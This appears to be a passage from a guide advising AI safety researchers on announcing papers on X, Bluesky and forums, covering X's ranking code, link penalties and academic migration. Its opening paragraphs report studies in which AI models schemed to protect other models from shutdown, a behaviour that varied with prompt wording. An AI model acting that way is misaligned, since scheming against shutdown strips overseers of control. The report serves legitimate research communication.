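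The argument over prompt wording came up again in 2026, when researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether AI models would protect other models from being shut down. Fortune's headline, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), names no model, condition or rate, and "will" makes the behaviour sound certain. The article is more careful. It describes separate work by a Google DeepMind team, which found that scheming dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. The team added that businesses almost never use prompts that stress it.

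Dawn Song, who co-wrote the Berkeley–Santa Cruz study, told Fortune that her team's prompts had not stressed the importance of completing tasks or goals. This answers the most obvious objection, though a model might still behave differently in ordinary use. Critics now routinely ask about prompt wording, so an author announcing this kind of study should describe the wording in the second post.

Authors have less control over what other people write. The people who run large paper-sharing accounts post too quickly to read every paper closely, and others may work only from the abstract or someone else's post. An author can give them an accurate summary to copy by posting a thread on the day the paper appears. If an inaccurate summary spreads anyway, the author can reply with the correct figure and the condition under which it holds, and ask the person who posted the summary to share the correction.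 A polite reply is more likely to work, since that person may have misread a number.

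## Choosing between X, Bluesky and other places to post

X is still the best place for most AI safety authors to post a thread first, because more of the researchers they want to reach are probably there. But an author who posts only on X depends on one company's ranking rules and misses readers who aren't there. Copying the thread to Bluesky and keeping a permanent summary elsewhere takes about an hour and solves much of this.

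### What depending on X means

X now belongs to a company that develops AI. X merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed xAI in February 2026. The combined company renamed itself SpaceXAI that July (Hutchinson, 2026, *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI*). It makes the Grok models and uses data from X in its AI work. A safety researcher who posts on X about a fault in Grok therefore relies on Grok's developer to distribute the post. X may not bury such posts, but an author would struggle to find out if it did.

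X fills its For You feed with posts that a ranking model expects each person to respond to. In August 2026 it published much more of the code behind this feed, and a blogger worked through it with the help of AI. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model estimates how likely a person is to take each of about sixty actions, such as liking a post, replying to it or opening its link. X combines these estimates into a score and then adjusts it. Three of the adjustments work against threads:

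- When several posts by one author compete for places in someone's feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%.
- Replies lose a quarter of their score, even among the author's followers. Every post in a thread after the first is technically a reply.
- If several posts from one conversation qualify for the feed, X keeps only the one with the highest score.

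Most people will therefore come across a single post from a thread, usually the first. This is another reason to follow Nanda's advice and put the whole finding in that post.

Authors shouldn't plan around the finer details of X's ranking algorithm, because X keeps changing them. Peter Mick, an X user who uses an AI model to read each release of the code, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X had changed the weight on the predicted chance of a reader marking a post "not interested" four times between August and December 2026. In August, X gave an extra chance to some new posts from accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, according to Mick, the limit was 50,000. He also found that X had begun checking whether posts push people to reply, share or click, though he couldn't confirm that it was already marking them down. It is therefore safer to ask colleagues for reposts privately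 than in the thread.

X can also restrict a particular post or account. In August it released a tool that shows users any labels that might limit their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*), and in September it expanded its performance report. An author whose thread gets almost no views can check these before concluding that nobody was interested.

### Whether to put the link in the first post

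Nanda's rule against linking to the paper in the first post made sense when posts with links reached far fewer people. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) compared posts with and without external links and found that the median visibility of posts with links was about eight times lower in a set about the war in Ukraine and four times lower in a set about the US elections. The posts may have differed in other ways, but a small test gave a similar result. In October 2024, Jesse Colombo posted the same content with and without a link. The post with the link got 3,670 views and the one without got 65,400, according to PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them*.

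X's management says the link penalty has ended. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then head of product, told Mark Zuckerberg on X that Zuckerberg no longer needed to put links in replies. Musk added, "We haven't for over a year." Kanchwala, in *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed*, reports that some users wanted stronger evidence before changing their habits. Bier left the job about a week later and stayed on as an adviser.

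The best available figures come from Buffer, which sells tools for scheduling posts. Its analysis of 18.8 million posts, *Does X Premium Really Boost Your Reach?*, showed that median engagement for non-paying accounts had fallen to zero by March 2025 for posts in general. *Do Posts with Links Affect Content Performance on X?* reported that the median link post from these accounts had also received no engagement since that month. Because the fall wasn't limited to link posts, the zero for links doesn't show that X was still penalising them. Buffer's *How the Twitter (X) Algorithm Works in 2026* gives median engagement rates of 2.25% for link posts and 3.56% for plain text, a much smaller gap than those from 2024.

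PPC Land suspected a hidden penalty on posts with links. The code that X released in January 2026 had no rule against links, but it didn't predict link clicks either. People who follow a link often leave without liking or replying, so PPC Land argued that the model would learn to rank these posts lower. This was a guess about the model's behavior, and it is weaker now that the August code includes opening a link among its actions.

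X probably no longer penalizes posts with links, or does so only slightly. An author can put the link in the first post if it fits beside the finding and the figure. Posting just a title and a link is a worse choice, because Musk has said that links with little context still get weak distribution. Putting the link at the end of the thread is also fine, since most people won't click it wherever it is.

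Paying for X may matter more. In Buffer's data, median engagement for paying accounts rose from about 0.3% to 0.4% between late 2024 and mid-2025, while for free accounts it fell from 0.15% to zero. The subscription may not explain the whole difference, since people who pay may also post better material. Still, a student with a free account has more reason to ask a senior co-author to repost the thread.

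### Who moved to Bluesky

Some academics had already tried moving to Mastodon, a similar network, after Musk bought Twitter in 2022. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) found that posts about the move got more attention on Twitter than on Mastodon, which suggests that most of the audience had stayed on Twitter.

The move to Bluesky was larger. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, tracked 276,431 academics who had Twitter accounts. They used a language model to match the names and descriptions on these accounts with those on all 16.7 million Bluesky accounts. By December 2024, 18% of the academics had opened a Bluesky account, as had 27% of those who had used Twitter at all since the start of 2024.

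Most academics who joined Bluesky didn't leave X. By early 2025, 18.6% of them had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who hadn't joined. But only 17.9% of those who joined were inactive on X, compared with 31.4% of those who hadn't. The heaviest Twitter users were the most likely to join Bluesky, and Quelle and colleagues think they wanted a backup in case of trouble on X.

*Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky* (Shiffman and Wester, 2025), a survey of 813 scientists, science communicators and educators, gave a very different impression. Of these, 39.9% had deleted their Twitter accounts, 48.0% had kept theirs but used them much less or not at all, and only 11.4% were still active. Three-quarters of those who had used Twitter for professional networking said it had become much less useful for that.

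But only people already using Bluesky could take the survey. Shiffman recruited them largely through his own accounts and had previously advised scientists to abandon Twitter. The survey is good evidence of why people who liked Bluesky had moved, but it can't show how many scientists moved, and its title is broader than the sample allows. Quelle and colleagues, who didn't rely on volunteers, also studied Twitter users who had joined Bluesky. The share who had deleted their old accounts was less than half that in Shiffman's survey.

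Neither study followed people into 2026, so neither can show how many are still active on Bluesky. Some of the 18% who opened accounts may never have posted.

An author's own contacts are a better guide than the average, because academics tended to move when people they knew did. Quelle and colleagues tested this using a Brazilian court's suspension of X on 30 August 2024. About 7% of the Brazilian academics in the study joined Bluesky within 30 days. Academics in other countries could still use X, but those who followed several Brazilians then became more likely to join Bluesky. An author can search Bluesky for the twenty researchers who most need to see the paper and check when each last posted.

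### What AI researchers did

Computer scientists were less likely to move to Bluesky than most academics. In the study by Quelle and colleagues, 15.7% of academics in engineering and computer science joined, compared with 26.8% in the social sciences and 31.3% in the arts and humanities. There seems to be no similar count for AI safety researchers, and a study of academics would miss the many who work at companies or non-profits. Nanda has used Bluesky, but often to link back to his posts on X.

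The choice should probably depend on the paper's subject. Someone with an interpretability paper mainly needs to reach machine learning researchers and can expect to find most of them on X. Someone who writes about AI law, labour markets or public attitudes has more potential readers among social scientists, so posting on Bluesky is more likely to be worth the effort.

AI researchers may also be less welcome on Bluesky. In November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a collection of one million Bluesky posts for machine learning research. Many users were furious that nobody had asked for their consent, and he took it down and apologised. Anyone can collect public posts from Bluesky, which is also how Quelle and colleagues could examine every account, so leaving X for Bluesky doesn't prevent AI companies from training on a user's posts.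 An author who shares a dataset or a study of social media users on Bluesky should explain in the thread where the data came from and whether people agreed to its use.

### The case for staying off X

Some people in AI safety think researchers shouldn't use X at all, mainly because of how it affects people's thinking. Someone who posts there finds out within minutes whether others approve. The critics argue that people who spend long enough in this loop start to think like the posts, which are short, reactive, lacking in context and concerned with status. This would harm alignment researchers more than most people, because their work depends on thinking clearly about unsolved problems. Wei's habit of thinking up tweets for likes was a mild form of this effect.

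Some evidence suggests that X's algorithmic feed can change users' political views. In a 2023 experiment described in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Those with the algorithmic feed used X more and adopted more conservative policy priorities. Switching people back to the chronological feed did little to change their views. Another team compared 715 users' feeds with the values they had reported in a survey. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values, because people often engage with things they dislike.

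Neither team measured whether anyone reasoned worse or did poorer research, so the critics' central claim is still untested. But it is plausible, and a researcher who has noticed the effect can act on it without waiting for a trial.

The critics also object that work posted only on X is hard to reach. Someone without an account can often open a single post but not read the rest of the thread. If the author deletes the account or makes it private, every link to the thread stops working. An explanation that exists only in a reply on X is a poor source to cite, and people who avoid the site on principle will never see it.

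The usual reason to choose X is that the audience is there, and for technical AI work this still seems right. The large paper-sharing accounts built their followings on Twitter, and Perez relies on it to keep up with the field. A junior author who stays off X gives up a chance to be noticed, which a well-known researcher needs less.

Both sides can be partly right, because posting a thread doesn't require reading the feed. An author can write the thread in a document, post it, answer questions from the notifications page for two days and then log out. Some critics accept that this does less harm than ordinary use. Anyone who finds that hard can ask a co-author or their organisation to post the thread and pass on the questions. I think a researcher who is prone to checking likes should ask someone else to post from the start.

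### A routine for posting in several places

The permanent copy should come first, with the paper on arXiv and a summary on the author's own page or a forum such as LessWrong. A summary on a personal page can reuse the thread's text and figures, but a forum post needs rewriting because forum readers expect a connected argument and tend to dislike pasted threads. The summary should have a date so that readers can see whether it has changed.

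The author posts the thread on X and copies it to Bluesky the same day. Bluesky allows 300 characters per post, so posts written for X's old limit of 280 will fit. Handles need checking, because a co-author's X handle may belong to a stranger on Bluesky or not exist there. Only 53% of the academics whom Quelle and colleagues matched across the two sites used the same handle on both.

The Bluesky version should be the full thread. The reason to post on Bluesky is to reach people who left X or can't log in, and a post that only links to X doesn't help them.

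The times below are rough estimates for an author who has already written the thread.

| Extra task | Time |
|---|---|
| Put a summary and the figures on a personal page | 20 minutes |
| Copy the thread to Bluesky and correct the names | 20 minutes |
| Answer questions on Bluesky over two days | 20 minutes |
| Open a Bluesky account and find contacts (first time only) | 1 hour |
| Rewrite the thread as a forum post (optional) | Half a day |

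A new Bluesky user should spend most of the set-up hour finding people they already know. In the study by Quelle and colleagues, academics who followed 10 percentage points more of their available Twitter contacts on the first day went on to have 12.6% more active days on Bluesky. Following people may not be the cause, since keener users probably follow more people and are also more active, but a user who follows nobody has little reason to come back.

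Cross-posting also makes corrections slower. An author who finds a mistake has to fix the summary and then post the correction on both networks, with a link to the corrected version. If an author can't keep up with both, it is better to post the thread on one network and a short note on the other linking to the summary.

After three or four papers, the author can check whether Bluesky has brought useful questions, new collaborators or readers who hadn't seen the paper elsewhere. If it hasn't, the author can stop copying threads there and spend that time on the forum post.
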